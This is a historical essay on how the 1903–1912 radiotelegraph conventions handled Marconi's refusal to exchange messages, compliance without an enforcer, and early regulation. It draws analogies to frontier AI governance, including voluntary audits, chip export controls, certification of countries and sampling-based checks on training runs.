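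Cardarelli's figure would have excluded most of the competition. Waterbury put the usual working range for ships at 30 to 40 miles (about 50 to 65 kilometres) and the range that manufacturers advertised at 100 to 125 miles (about 160 to 200 kilometres). The rule would have protected the company that had already built the most powerful stations, though it looked like a guarantee of quality. Bordelongue asked who would decide which systems were good enough, and most delegations preferred open competition.

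Lamb objected that British companies had built their stations under a law that imposed no conditions on them, and that it was unfair to open these stations to every competitor without compensation. He proposed a higher charge for messages from ships with a different system. Bordelongue replied that the cable companies already had to accept everyone's messages, and that he saw no reason to treat a much younger industry more generously. Sydow did not accept that governments owed anything to companies they had never authorised.

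### Britain's promise to the company

In 1904 Parliament gave the Post Office power to control radio stations in the United Kingdom. That August, Marconi's company agreed with the Post Office to exchange messages with other systems if Britain joined a treaty that required it. For seven years the company could add a surcharge to each of these messages, up to the ordinary coast-station charge. Lykkebo found that if the company could not collect this surcharge, the British state had to pay it.

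At the maximum rates of 1906, the full surcharge would have raised the radio charge for a ten-word message from 10 francs to 16 for a ship with a competitor's set.

Britain could avoid this bill if other countries agreed to the surcharge. On 2 September 1904, Lamb wrote privately to the telegraph administrations of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden to ask for their views. Only Niels Meyer, the director of the Danish telegraphs, openly supported the idea. His service had no radio stations yet, so it had little to lose. In return for his support, he asked Britain to help bring the planned international radio bureau to Copenhagen, but Lamb refused. The other administrations gave evasive answers.

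Historians disagree about why Britain defended Marconi's position. One group argues that Britain wanted to help a company whose stations would be useful to the empire in wartime. Elisabeth Bruton argues that the company's interests played no part, and that the navy wanted to keep its own communications secret. The letters Lykkebo found suggest that the Post Office simply wanted to make other countries share a cost it had taken on. This does not rule out the naval explanation, since the navy and the Post Office could have supported the same policy for different reasons.

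### The settlement of 1906

Article 1 of the 1906 radio convention left it to each government to make private operators follow the rules, so the convention placed no obligations directly on companies. Article 3 required coast stations and ships to exchange messages "without distinction of the wireless telegraph system". Howeth's copy of the treaty shows that a station could still limit itself to certain kinds of correspondence, but could not refuse to exchange messages with a ship because of the make of its equipment.

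Opponents claimed that different systems could not work together reliably. The American delegates replied that their navy had used eight systems on its ships and coast stations for three years, and had found that a combination of parts from several makers worked better than any one system.

Britain could not accept Article 3 as it stood without breaking its contracts with Marconi, and its delegates hinted that they might leave. The other governments kept the article but added an exemption. Each government could choose which coast stations to exempt, and how many, as long as it opened others in the same region that served the public adequately. Eighteen of the 27 governments immediately declared that they would not use the exemption. Britain, France, Italy and Japan were among the nine that kept the option.

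The exemption protected the contracts without leaving ships cut off. It was also expensive to use, because a government that exempted a Marconi station had to provide an open one nearby. But it relied heavily on good faith, since each government judged for itself whether the replacement station met the public's needs.

The American delegation then proposed the same duty for messages between ships. The chief British delegate said his side would fight this "tooth and nail". According to Howeth, the Italians admitted they agreed with the Americans but could not vote for the proposal because of their contracts. Britain offered to accept the duty for messages about saving life and property. The Americans refused, partly because an operator who could decide which messages were urgent could still turn others away.

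The conference adopted the duty in a separate agreement so that Britain and Italy could sign the main convention without it. Twenty-one governments signed both, while Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal signed only the convention. As Tower explained to Washington, the separate agreement kept Britain in the conference without forcing its delegates to break their government's contracts.

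Italy's delegation declared that the country could not ratify the convention until its contracts with Marconi and his company expired, unless it negotiated an earlier date. Marconi described one such contract to American senators in 1912, in testimony the Senate published as *Testimony of Guglielmo Marconi, recalled*. Under it, Italy paid nothing for his patents, and in return its coast stations used only his equipment for commercial messages, though its navy could use any equipment. Solari had told the 1903 conference that the contract of that year allowed its terms on exchanging messages to change if governments reached an international understanding, so it is unclear why Italy still thought it could not ratify.

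Marconi's company lost one vote at Berlin and won another. Delegates rejected the British surcharge by a large majority, even though Britain now proposed to make it optional for each country. But they voted 13 to 12 to delete a German clause that would have stopped governments from hiring any contractor that refused to exchange messages with other systems. France argued that the clause was unnecessary once everyone had accepted the general duty to exchange messages. Denmark also voted for deletion, because it might want the company to build a link to its North Atlantic territories.

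The company had its own man in the room. Its managing director, Cuthbert Hall, attended as the representative of Montenegro.

### Patents, free use and compensation

President Roosevelt sent the treaty to the US Senate, where a committee began hearings on 15 January 1908. John Griggs, a former US attorney general and president of the American Marconi company, led the opposition. He argued that the convention was unconstitutional and premature, but his main complaints were about property.

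One objection was that competitors would use a network they had not paid for. Marconi's company had taken the risk of building stations when few others would. If those stations had to answer everybody, a German manufacturer could sell cheaper sets to shipowners without building any stations of its own. Griggs called this an enforced partnership in which Marconi supplied everything and the Germans nothing.

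The company would still have been paid, because a coast station kept its charge for every message it handled, whatever radio set the ship carried. Officials from the army, the navy and the Department of Commerce and Labor told the senators that a business serving the public had to do so on reasonable terms. American law already treated telegraph companies as common carriers, which could not choose their customers freely.

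The coast charge answered the complaint about unpaid use better than the complaint about lost sales. It paid for handling messages but did not replace the royalties, potentially large, that Marconi's company would lose when shipowners bought from someone else. The officials' position implied that the company had no right to compensation for this loss, because it came from losing the power to refuse service rather than from losing the stations.

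Griggs also argued that the treaty's maximum rates were too low, since the company could not cover its costs and earn a return even at its current, higher rates. The officials replied that lower prices and open access might bring in more traffic, and that the company had not objected to the rates at Berlin or before a committee of the British Parliament. They also quoted Henry Babington Smith, a British delegate, who considered the limits rather high for ordinary stations. But they conceded that nobody could settle the matter without examining the company's investment and running costs.

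The patent argument rested on the Marconi company's belief that most other systems infringed its patents. Its British lawyers advised that regularly exchanging messages with those systems would probably weaken any infringement suit against their owners, because a court might conclude that the company had accepted the infringement. British officials doubted this. They reasoned that each station used its own apparatus, so receiving a signal from a competitor's transmitter did not give the competitor permission to use a Marconi invention.

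The British government's law officers took a position between the two. They thought that exchanging messages with competitors voluntarily would harm the company's case, but that doing so under a legal obligation would not, provided the company sued infringers within a reasonable time. On this view, a compulsory rule protected the company's patents better than a voluntary one.

Other American firms divided according to their interests. The National Electric Signaling Company, which had valuable patents, sided with Marconi. One of its lawyers warned that the treaty would reduce everyone to the level of the poorest apparatus. The Massie company, a small firm with equipment on passenger ships in the north-east, thought shipowners should solve the problem by refusing to buy systems that would not communicate with others. United Wireless, a large competitor that wanted access to Marconi's stations,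 supported ratification.

The treaty's opponents succeeded in delaying it. By February, Republican senators had reportedly agreed to leave it in committee while the navy watched how the companies behaved, and to revive it if the companies ignored distress calls or refused to cooperate. Howeth attributes the delay to the party's reluctance to antagonise business further in an election year, and notes that the delay helped a company under British control.

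### Why the company gave way

The convention came into force elsewhere in July 1908, and the next year the Post Office bought the Marconi company's public coast stations in Britain. A shipowner who bought a competitor's set no longer had to worry about whether the company would answer. The seven-year surcharge agreement expired in August 1911.

By then the company had found other ways to make money. In 1911 an English court upheld its most important patent, on tuned circuits, so the company could collect royalties from competitors without refusing to exchange messages with them. It had also agreed with its German rival to equip German merchant ships jointly and divide the profits. In 1912 its American branch took over the business of United Wireless, which had infringed its patents.

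Marconi told the United States Senate in April 1912 that his company already worked under the Berlin terms in Britain, Spain and France. He also described a new contract, not yet approved by Parliament, to build long-distance stations across the British empire. The government would pay a fixed sum for each station and then 10 per cent of the station's receipts for 28 years, with a right to end the arrangement after 18.

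The US Senate approved the Berlin treaty in April 1912. The London conference that opened that June removed the remaining exceptions to the duty to exchange messages between ships. Britain, Italy and Japan announced that they now accepted this duty, according to *Ocean Weather Warnings* (1912) in the Marconigraph, the Marconi company's own magazine. According to German figures in the magazine, the number of merchant ships with radio had grown from 52 to 926 in four years, and coast stations open to general public traffic from 14 to 155.

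The company's 1908 prediction that the treaty would practically destroy the advantages of its inventions was wrong. By 1912 the company was larger than ever and had a secure income from governments. The treaty may deserve only part of the credit, since the company's patents and the fast growth of radio also helped. The intercommunication requirement took away one way of excluding competitors, but the company still had its patents, its experience and the largest network.

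The companies also gained a more official place in the negotiations. Representatives of eleven radio firms attended in London, including Marconi himself. The French company Compagnie Générale Radiotélégraphique sent two men named Bordelongue and Sins. Two of the French government's delegates in 1903 had the same names, so both men seem to have moved to the industry they once helped to regulate.

### Why testing and delay are harder to accept

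Marconi's company resisted connecting with its competitors. Governments want frontier AI developers to let outsiders test and audit their models, but are not asking them to let competitors use their data centres. Some proposals would also make developers wait before taking the next step.

Exchanging messages with stations that used rival systems eventually brought Marconi's company more traffic. An audit may help a developer win customers' trust, but it mainly takes money and staff time, and it could uncover a reason not to release a product. A delay costs more, especially if competitors keep working. Self-interest may therefore never lead frontier developers to accept rules requiring audits or delays, although it led Marconi's company to accept intercommunication.

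The property argument is weaker against testing than it was against intercommunication. Testing a model does not take customers from its developer or give a competitor free use of the developer's equipment. Secrecy is a better objection, because a thorough evaluator may learn about unreleased abilities or training methods that would be valuable to a competitor.

The 1906 agreement required governments to exchange the information that other stations needed to communicate, such as wavelengths and opening hours, but Article 7 let stations operate additional devices without publishing the details. Under the British agreement of 1904, Marconi's company also did not have to reveal how its apparatus worked. An AI agreement could likewise require developers to report test results and serious failures while letting them keep weights and training methods confidential. Evaluators might still need to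 see some of the confidential material, so they would need strict security and rules against working for a competitor.

Governments could also compensate AI developers for delays, but they would then have a financial reason to shorten those delays. The British state had a similar incentive after it promised to cover Marconi's losses, and it spent two years trying to pass the cost on to other countries through a surcharge.

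### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the White House that the public needed to be confident the technology worked as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

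The original text contained no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on several, which a Reuters report sets out in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including checks that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways |
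| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

Like the 1906 convention, the accord leaves day-to-day operating details to the companies. But the companies made the accord's promises themselves, whereas under the convention's Article 1 governments promised to make their companies comply. The accord has no penalties for missing a deadline (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The White House is considering whether to give it legal force.

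The choice of auditors could matter more than the deadlines. A ship's operator knew at once when a coast station refused a message and could complain, but the public cannot see whether an AI auditor has asked hard questions or had access to the right model. If a company selects and pays its own auditor, the auditor also has a reason not to upset the company. Governments reduce the same problem in financial auditing with licences, professional standards and legal liability. AI auditors will need similar rules, or companies could meet every deadline without learning much about the safety of their models.

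The accord is still worth having because it gives each company a team responsible for safety and an outside auditor who may find something its own staff missed. Legislators could also use the first audits to learn what a compulsory system should require.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic published in November 2026, proposes a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

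David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry or its leading firms shape regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. Anthropic is one of the most advanced developers, and established companies often benefit from rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow.

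Italy's proposal of 1903 is a good example of what Sacks fears. It would have required a range of 300 to 400 kilometres, which few companies besides Marconi's could have met, though it sounded like a reasonable demand for quality. AI rules could have a similar effect through fixed costs. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns $100 million.

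The charge fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Risk assessments and resident evaluators could burden small firms, depending on where Congress sets the threshold for a frontier developer. The waiting period would mostly hold back the leaders, because only a company with a much stronger model would have to wait. A company seeking only protection from competitors would be unlikely to propose this, since a 60-day wait could erase Anthropic's entire lead if it were 60 days ahead of a foreign developer outside the law.

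A proposal can be right even if it serves its author's interests. Germany supported open exchange of messages to help Telefunken, and United Wireless supported it to gain the use of Marconi's stations, but it was also better for ships at sea. Legislators can judge the AI plan by asking who would have to comply, who would choose the evaluators and whether a new company could meet the requirements at a reasonable cost. On the choice of evaluators, the accord that Trump signed is more open to the charge of self-interest than Amodei's plan, because it leaves companies to hire their own auditors.

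### Do governments depend on AI developers?

Britain and Italy depended on Marconi for their coast stations. Italy had also promised to keep the details of his apparatus secret, and the British navy used his system. These commitments determined how both countries voted in 1906. The United States had bought from many suppliers and had no such contracts, which Howeth considers the main reason for its delegation's success.

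Governments now buy AI from several companies. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A department that has built its work around one model may find switching slow and expensive, but it has more choice than Italy had. No published AI contract is known to prevent a government from joining a safety agreement, as Marconi's contracts did.

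Buying from several companies protects a government less from pressure when all of them would have to follow the same rule. If the leading developers jointly opposed a limit on training, changing supplier would not help. The government would also need their help to understand what it was regulating. Waterbury complained in 1903 that only Marconi's own experts knew how the company's most powerful stations worked. The British and American AI institutes have been able to test some models before release largely because the developers agreed to give them access.

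The American government also relies on these companies in its rivalry with China. In May 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models because of objections to the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). He later signed a version that described the reviews as voluntary collaboration. No contract required this, but the government had come to see the companies' progress as a national advantage. That view may limit the government's freedom more than Marconi's contracts limited Britain's, because it has no expiry date.

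Governments can at least avoid signing new contracts of the kind that held Italy back. Before the 1906 conference, Britain advised its colonies to license a radio company only if it agreed in advance to follow any international convention that the colony's government later joined. Governments could put the same condition into AI contracts and data centre permits now, before they agree on a treaty. They could also revive the German clause that failed by one vote, and refuse to buy from any developer that rejects independent testing.

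## How compliance was secured without an enforcer

The early radio treaties gave no one the power to inspect a foreign station, fine a company or put a government on trial, and the telegraph union had no such powers either. Governments relied instead on their own licensing laws, published information, and their right to refuse messages from outsiders.

### Licences, complaints and arbitration

Article 19 of the 1906 convention committed each government to take the measures needed to carry out the treaty, or to propose them to its legislature. This was a fairly weak promise, since a government could keep it by proposing a law that its legislature then rejected. Article 20 also required governments to send one another their radio laws, so each could at least see which others had passed one.

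Many governments already had the legal power they needed. When Sydow asked the delegates at Berlin in 1903 about their laws, those from France, Austria, Hungary and Russia replied that radio was a state monopoly, according to ITU's translation of the minutes. Waterbury said the American government's power over wireless messages entering or leaving the country was absolute. But Congress did not pass a general radio law until 1912.

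The 1906 regulations, which Howeth reprints with the convention, required a licence for a private station on a ship and a certificate for its operator. The company had to get the licence from the government whose flag the ship flew. If someone broke the rules, that government's administration had to establish who was responsible. It could withdraw the operator's certificate, or the ship's licence if the fault lay with the equipment or with orders the operator had received.

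If a ship broke the rules, a foreign administration could complain to the ship's own administration. If the ship kept breaking the rules and complaints had no effect, the foreign administration could give notice and allow its coast stations to refuse the ship's messages.

Article 18 allowed two governments to submit a dispute over the meaning or application of the treaty to arbitration, but only if both agreed. Each then chose another government with no interest in the matter as an arbitrator. If the two arbitrators disagreed, they chose a third government. If they could not agree on a third, each proposed a candidate and the host government of the international bureau drew lots to decide.

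A government that expected to lose could therefore decline to take part. But either government could insist on arbitration in disputes over a ship that a foreign administration had cut off, or wanted to cut off, for repeated offences. Even then, nobody could enforce the arbitrators' decision.

### What operators could hear and check

Every operator within range could hear a station that interfered with other stations' messages. When a public coast station told a ship that its calls were disturbing traffic, the ship had to stop calling immediately. Most such breaches probably ended at that point, without any government hearing of them.

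The published station list made formal complaints easier because it gave each station's nationality alongside its call letters. An operator who heard a ship using the wrong wavelength could look up its call letters and find out which government to complain to.

Telegrams also left written records. Administrations and companies had to keep the originals for at least twelve months, and ships had to send theirs to their own administration every month where practicable. The accounts between countries listed each radio telegram separately. If a ship's operator overcharged a passenger or failed to pass on the coast station's share of the charge, officials in two countries had records they could compare.

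The negotiators of 1903 also avoided some rules that they did not expect they could enforce. General Adolphus Greely, an American delegate, advised against requiring ships to exchange messages with each other on the high seas, partly because nobody could make them do it. Sydow agreed that this would be very difficult to enforce. Bordelongue hoped that ships' operators would follow the coast station rules among themselves anyway, because ignoring them could spoil the service they all used.

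The German hosts had also suggested discussing whether governments should set up an official check on stations' compliance, but the delegates do not seem to have taken up the question.

### Refusing messages from outside the treaty

Article 14 of the 1906 convention let each government set the terms on which it would accept messages to or from stations outside the treaty. A member's coast stations could refuse to accept messages from a non-member's ship or to transmit messages to it. But if a station accepted a message, it had to charge the ordinary rate and see that the message was forwarded.

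Distress calls were different. Article 9 gave them absolute priority and made no exception for ships from non-member countries.

The German government had proposed a much stronger rule in 1903. Under its draft, a company in a non-member country "shall be excluded" if it refused to communicate with ships using other systems or deliberately made communication difficult. France suggested applying the same idea through licences. A member would let a company operate coast stations on its territory only if the company followed the treaty at all its stations, including those abroad.

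Suppose Marconi's company had ten stations in member countries and five in countries outside the treaty. Under the French proposal, the company could have lost its licences for the ten if it refused a competitor's messages at one of the five. It could not have escaped the rule by refusing messages only at its stations in non-member countries.

The British delegate, Lamb, wanted to limit the duty to stations on members' territory. Adalbert von Stibral of Austria replied that this would amount to deleting the article. The American delegates said that their law could not make a company follow international rules in a country that had not accepted them. In the final protocol, governments merely kept the right to make such arrangements among themselves. The delegates predicted that their governments would take part, except for those of Britain, Italy and the United States, who made no such prediction.

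### The arithmetic of exclusion

If 20 administrations are members and a twenty-first stays out, the outsider loses uniform terms with 20 partners, while each member loses them with only one. The members lose as much in total as the outsider does, but they share the loss, and each still has uniform terms with the other 19.

The pressure depends on the outsider being alone. The table splits 21 administrations into members and outsiders, under the assumption that the outsiders have their own agreement.

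| Members | Outsiders | Partners each outsider loses | Partners each member loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 15 | 6 | 15 | 6 |
| 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

In the last case, neither group has much reason to give way. The outsider's size also matters. If traffic with a large outsider is worth five times as much to each member as traffic with another member, a member that excludes it loses 5 of a possible 24 units of value, or about 21 per cent.

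Members could also undermine the exclusion of outsiders themselves. A coast station that turned away an outsider's ship gave up income of up to 6 francs on a ten-word message, so each member had a reason to leave the refusing to others. Article 14 allowed members to refuse but did not require it, so a boycott itself depended on their restraint.

Exclusion also applied only to benefits that members could withhold. In a House of Commons debate on the treaty (Hansard, 1907), Stephen Gwynn, the member for Galway, argued that Britain did not need to join to keep public traffic off the wavelengths its navy wanted. The treaty would bind foreign ships anyway, and Britain could impose the same rule on its own ships through licences. Gwynn had found a real weakness, because a clear wavelength helps everyone in range, including countries outside the treaty. But staying outside would not give Britain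 the right to have foreign coast stations answer its ships.

The member who opened the debate said that Britain owned more wireless stations than all other nations combined, so it had less to fear from exclusion than most countries. Britain still joined, and the British Treaty Series' *International Radiotelegraphic Convention* (1909) records that it deposited its ratification at Berlin on 30 June 1908, the day before the treaty took effect.

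Countries could leave on a year's notice, and the treaty would continue among the rest. The member who opened the debate doubted that Britain could leave in practice, because it could not easily go back to its old arrangements once the wireless service had changed. This was an argument against joining, but the same difficulty gave countries already in the treaty a reason to stay.

### The United States outside the treaty, 1908–1912

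When the Senate committee considered the treaty in 1908, 188 American commercial vessels carried radio, according to Howeth. After lobbying by Marconi's American company and others, the senators left the treaty in committee. It took effect elsewhere that July, and American ships had no right to service from its members' coast stations.

In practice, members do not seem to have enforced a strict boycott. Lieutenant Commander David Todd, head of the US Navy's radio division, told a meeting of naval engineers in November 1911 that foreign stations accepted messages from American ships "through courtesy only". Foreign ships off the American coast were often worse off. Some got no answer, and others learned that a station served only certain ships. Naval stations forwarded foreign ships' messages only if the recipient paid.

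Todd considered this position humiliating for a country with thousands of miles of coastline. But American companies could still do business, and the Senate went more than three years without approving the treaty.

Late in 1911, the treaty's members withdrew their invitation to the United States to attend the London conference planned for the following June. According to Howeth, the withdrawal spurred the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to act, and it reopened the matter on 21 February 1912. The committee's hearing, published as *International wireless telegraphy* (1912) and dated the same day, lasted only a few hours. The only opponent, the National Electric Signaling Company, repeated its earlier arguments that the treaty was premature and unjust to the firms that had developed radio.

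The Senate approved the treaty on 3 April 1912, twelve days before the *Titanic* sank. By then, Howeth writes, all the other signatories had ratified it. After the American government gave formal notice of ratification, the members renewed their invitation to the London conference. Rear Admiral John Edwards, who had argued for the treaty at the hearing, led the American delegation. At the end of the conference, the United States invited the members to hold the next one in Washington.

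Ratification also forced Congress to pass the law the treaty required. The Radio Act of August 1912 made commercial and amateur stations and their operators obtain licences. Without the treaty, Congress might have taken longer to regulate radio, although the navy and other departments had been asking it to for years.

The withdrawn invitation was only partly responsible. In the 1910 elections, Democrats won the House of Representatives and, together with about a dozen rebel Republicans, gained effective control of the Senate, which made it harder for business interests to block radio legislation. Withdrawing the invitation in 1908, before this shift, might have achieved little.

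Withdrawing the invitation was still a more effective form of exclusion than refusing messages. The London conference would revise the rules that American ships faced in foreign ports, and the United States would have no say in them without an invitation. The members also lost no income by withdrawing it, so no coast station had a financial reason to undermine the exclusion.

### When the method failed

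Listening to the air was a good way to discover interference, but it was hard to identify an operator who hid by leaving out the call letters or using another station's. Todd complained in 1911 that malicious interference could seriously hamper the government stations most useful to shipping. The convention did not require the bureau to record breaches, so it is hard to say how often they occurred or how many governments acted on complaints.

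Compliance also depended on each government having the legal power to control its own stations. By the mid-1920s, the United States had an informal understanding with Canada about which broadcasting wavelengths each would use. The Zenith company moved its Chicago station to one of Canada's wavelengths, and the American government took it to court. In April 1926 a federal judge ruled that the Radio Act of 1912 gave the government no power to hold a station to its assigned wavelength. Other stations soon changed wavelengths too, and Canada could do little until Congress passed a new law in 1927.

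Exclusion had little effect on a station that did not need to exchange messages. In 1933 Radio Luxembourg began broadcasting to Britain and other countries on a long wavelength that it had no international right to use. The British Post Office objected and would not provide a telephone line for the station's programmes, so the broadcasters recorded them in London and sent the discs to Luxembourg. The station needed listeners, who could tune in whether or not their governments approved.

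These were peacetime failures. In wartime, governments suspended much of the ordinary service altogether.

### A model that works alone

A frontier developer that breaks a safety agreement is more like Radio Luxembourg than a ship calling a coast station. The developer can run its trained model on its own computers, and the model can still write software or look for weaknesses in a computer network even if every other country refuses to deal with the developer.

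Publishing the weights makes exclusion weaker still, because withdrawing the developer's licence does nothing to the copies that other people have downloaded.

Some AI rules could still use a version of Article 14. If governments required AI agents to identify the person or company responsible for them, banks and shops could refuse to deal with agents that did not. An agent meant to buy things needs other businesses to accept its orders, so its developer would have a reason to comply. But the threat of refusal would not stop the same developer from training a dangerous model.

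Governments that want to limit AI training have to find something else that developers need. The nearest equivalents are computing chips and access to foreign customers.

### Chip controls

A few companies design the most advanced AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Since October 2022, the United States has used this concentration to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

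A developer can get around a ban on chip exports by renting chips in another country and using them over the internet. The United States addressed this with a rule on remote access in November 2026.

A rented chip is easier to control than an exported one because the owner of the data centre can refuse the next job, much as a coast station could refuse the next message. An exported chip can keep working for years after it is sold. In either case, a developer that has finished training keeps its model.

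The US chip controls resemble the French proposal of 1903, in that a government uses its power over something on its territory, or made with its technology, to influence what companies do elsewhere. The United States, which joined Britain in resisting that idea for radio, now uses it for chips. It has a great advantage because it controls technology that other countries cannot quickly replace.

That advantage may not last. A country outside the telegraph union could not replace the networks of twenty other countries, but a country without access to foreign chips can make its own, and the controls give it a stronger reason to try. Its chips may be slower and use more electricity, but a government that badly wants a model can pay for more of them. Countries and companies outside the controls also have a reason to sell or rent chips to the excluded buyer, the same temptation that undermined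 a boycott of outsiders' messages.

Article 16 of the radio convention let outside countries join. The United States ended its exclusion by ratifying the treaty and accepting the same rules as the other members. The chip controls, by contrast, offer China no safety rules that it could accept in return for chips. They may delay Chinese AI, and their supporters may consider that enough, but they give China little reason to join an agreement on limiting dangerous training.

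Governments could change this by allowing chip exports to any country, but only if it admitted inspectors and enforced a common limit on training. But a country that later broke the agreement would still have the chips, so suppliers might prefer to rent out computing power or deliver chips in stages.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes that an international AI organisation set standards for how governments oversee AI. The organisation would certify jurisdictions, usually countries, whose oversight met the standards, rather than individual companies or models. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export AI chips to uncertified jurisdictions.

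The proposal draws on civil aviation, among other fields. The American aviation authority checks whether a foreign government supervises its airlines to international standards. If the government does not, that country's airlines cannot start new services to the United States. An airline with a good safety record therefore has a reason to press its government to improve.

Under Article 1 of the radio convention, governments promised to make private companies comply. Certification would give governments much the same role, but would add a penalty, which Article 1 lacked. A developer that earned 70 per cent of its revenue in certified countries would have a strong reason to want its own country certified.

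The pressure would be much weaker on a developer that sold mainly at home, and weaker still on a government that wanted a model for its armed forces. Trager and colleagues limited their proposal to civilian AI. This limit makes the proposal easier for governments to accept, but a state could have its civilian oversight certified and still train a dangerous model in a military programme.

Customs officers would also have trouble applying the import ban. They cannot tell from a machine part which model helped design it, and a software company can use a foreign model without telling its customers. Governments would probably have to start with goods and services that give customers direct access to a model, such as chatbots and agents, and rely on audits for the rest.

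Certification would put strong pressure on one medium-sized country outside a large group. It would put less pressure on the United States and China if each led its own group, because companies on both sides would keep many of their customers (see the last row of the table). Both powers would therefore probably have to join at the start. Members would also need to make enforcing the import ban a condition of keeping their own certificates, since otherwise each would be tempted to buy cheap AI from outside while the others refused.

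### Checking how developers use their chips

Certification would require evidence that a country was keeping its promises. A government cannot directly observe another country training a model, but large training runs leave physical traces. The longer a breach goes undetected, the weaker the threat of retaliation.

Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. With 30,000 chips, the run takes about 96 days. If each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment use 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs 42 megawatts. Satellite images may show the buildings and cooling equipment, and electricity records may show the load, but inspectors cannot tell from this evidence whether the chips are training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions.

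Yonadav Shavit suggested a way to find out in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model. It has three parts:

1. Chips in large data centres would occasionally save a record of the model weights they were working on.
2. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to show inspectors how those weights came about and that the run followed the rules.
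3. Governments would track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock.

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. Suppose a country has declared a million, and a developer uses 30,000 of them, or 3 per cent, for a prohibited run. If inspectors choose *n* chips at random and can recognise the run from any one of the chips involved, their chance of finding it is

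1 − 0.97^*n*

With 100 chips, this is about 95 per cent. If better training methods let the developer do the same work with 3,000 chips, the chance falls to about 26 per cent, and the site would need only about 4 megawatts, making it much easier to hide. Inspectors would then have to take larger samples, and governments would have to lower the amount of computing power that triggers an inspection.

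Tracking the chips is the most important part and perhaps the hardest. Random checks cannot find a run on chips the country has not declared, and many advanced chips were sold before any such system existed. The saved records would also have to resist tampering by the data centre's owner, who has physical access to the machines. Developers and governments would worry that inspectors might steal weights or learn military secrets. Having inspectors work on secure computers inside the country could reduce that risk, but both sides would have to trust the equipment.

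Governments published the 1906 station list, but much of this information would have to stay confidential. Governments that joined an AI agreement could still publish the location, owner and capacity of large data centres and let inspectors see the rest. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might also find sites that a government had left off the list.

None of these methods can remove a model that already exists. They work best if inspectors find a prohibited training run while someone can still stop it. The 1906 procedure for cutting off a ship that broke the rules required complaints, repeated offences and notice first, which would be far too slow for a 96-day run. An AI agreement would need to let inspectors have a suspicious run paused before arbitration, with compensation for the developer if the inspectors were wrong.

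## Regulating a young technology, and what disasters changed

Governments that want the power to stop a dangerous training run have to agree on that power before the run starts, when they may know little about the model. The delegates at Berlin had a similar problem in 1903. Radio had worked outside the laboratory for less than ten years, and they disagreed about whether it was ready to be regulated.

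### Too early or too late

At the first sitting, the British delegate, Lamb, said the invention was still incomplete and nobody knew its possibilities or limits. According to the ITU's translation of the minutes, Lamb later questioned whether science had advanced far enough to prevent interference.

Bordelongue, speaking for France, thought the uncertainty was a reason to start regulating. He argued that while radio was new, governments could settle most questions without hurting anyone, but if they waited, companies would build businesses that later regulation would damage. He added that laws should change with the facts, so a gap in British law was no excuse for doing nothing.

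The American delegates shared Lamb's view of the science but considered detailed regulations impracticable and wanted the conference to agree on general principles instead. Solari, of Italy, warned that fixed rules for several systems would hold back inventors, although his own plan for a single temporary system would surely have held them back more.

Even supporters of regulation left some subjects unregulated. Wachenfeld, a German delegate, called it premature to regulate traffic between coast stations in different countries. Bordelongue agreed, partly because such rules might encourage investment in long-distance radio before it was commercially useful.

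David Collingridge described this as a general dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects, and by the time they know more, it is hard to change.

Events soon supported Bordelongue. By 1906 Britain and Italy had contracts with Marconi's company that stopped them from accepting the full duty to exchange messages. By 1908, when the US Senate took up the treaty, American radio companies had thousands of stockholders who opposed it, according to Howeth.

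### The American companies' objections

The best argument against the treaty in 1908 came from F. W. H. Clay, a lawyer for the National Electric Signaling Company. Clay told a senator that the treaty was "already out of date before adoption" because its provisions were specific to equipment that American inventors had already improved on. He thought a law could reasonably require stations not to interfere with each other, but should let them work out how. Walter Massie, who ran a smaller company, feared that inventors would have no reason to solve the problem of interference if a treaty had already dealt with it.

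Officials from the army, the navy and the Department of Commerce and Labor replied that waiting would only prolong the uncertainty. They argued that nobody could predict when radio would change enough to make the rules unsuitable, and that the United States could leave on a year's notice if the rules became harmful.

The argument resumed late in 1909, when Congressman Roberts of Massachusetts proposed a board to draft a plan for American radio within 30 days. The board would have had three members from government departments, three from industry and one independent scientist. At hearings that began in February 1910, the National Electric Signaling Company objected that at least three of the Berlin rules would have prevented important improvements that the army and navy were already using. The company also admitted to a selfish motive, and Howeth records its representatives as saying, "All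 that we ask is to be let alone."

### How the rules aged

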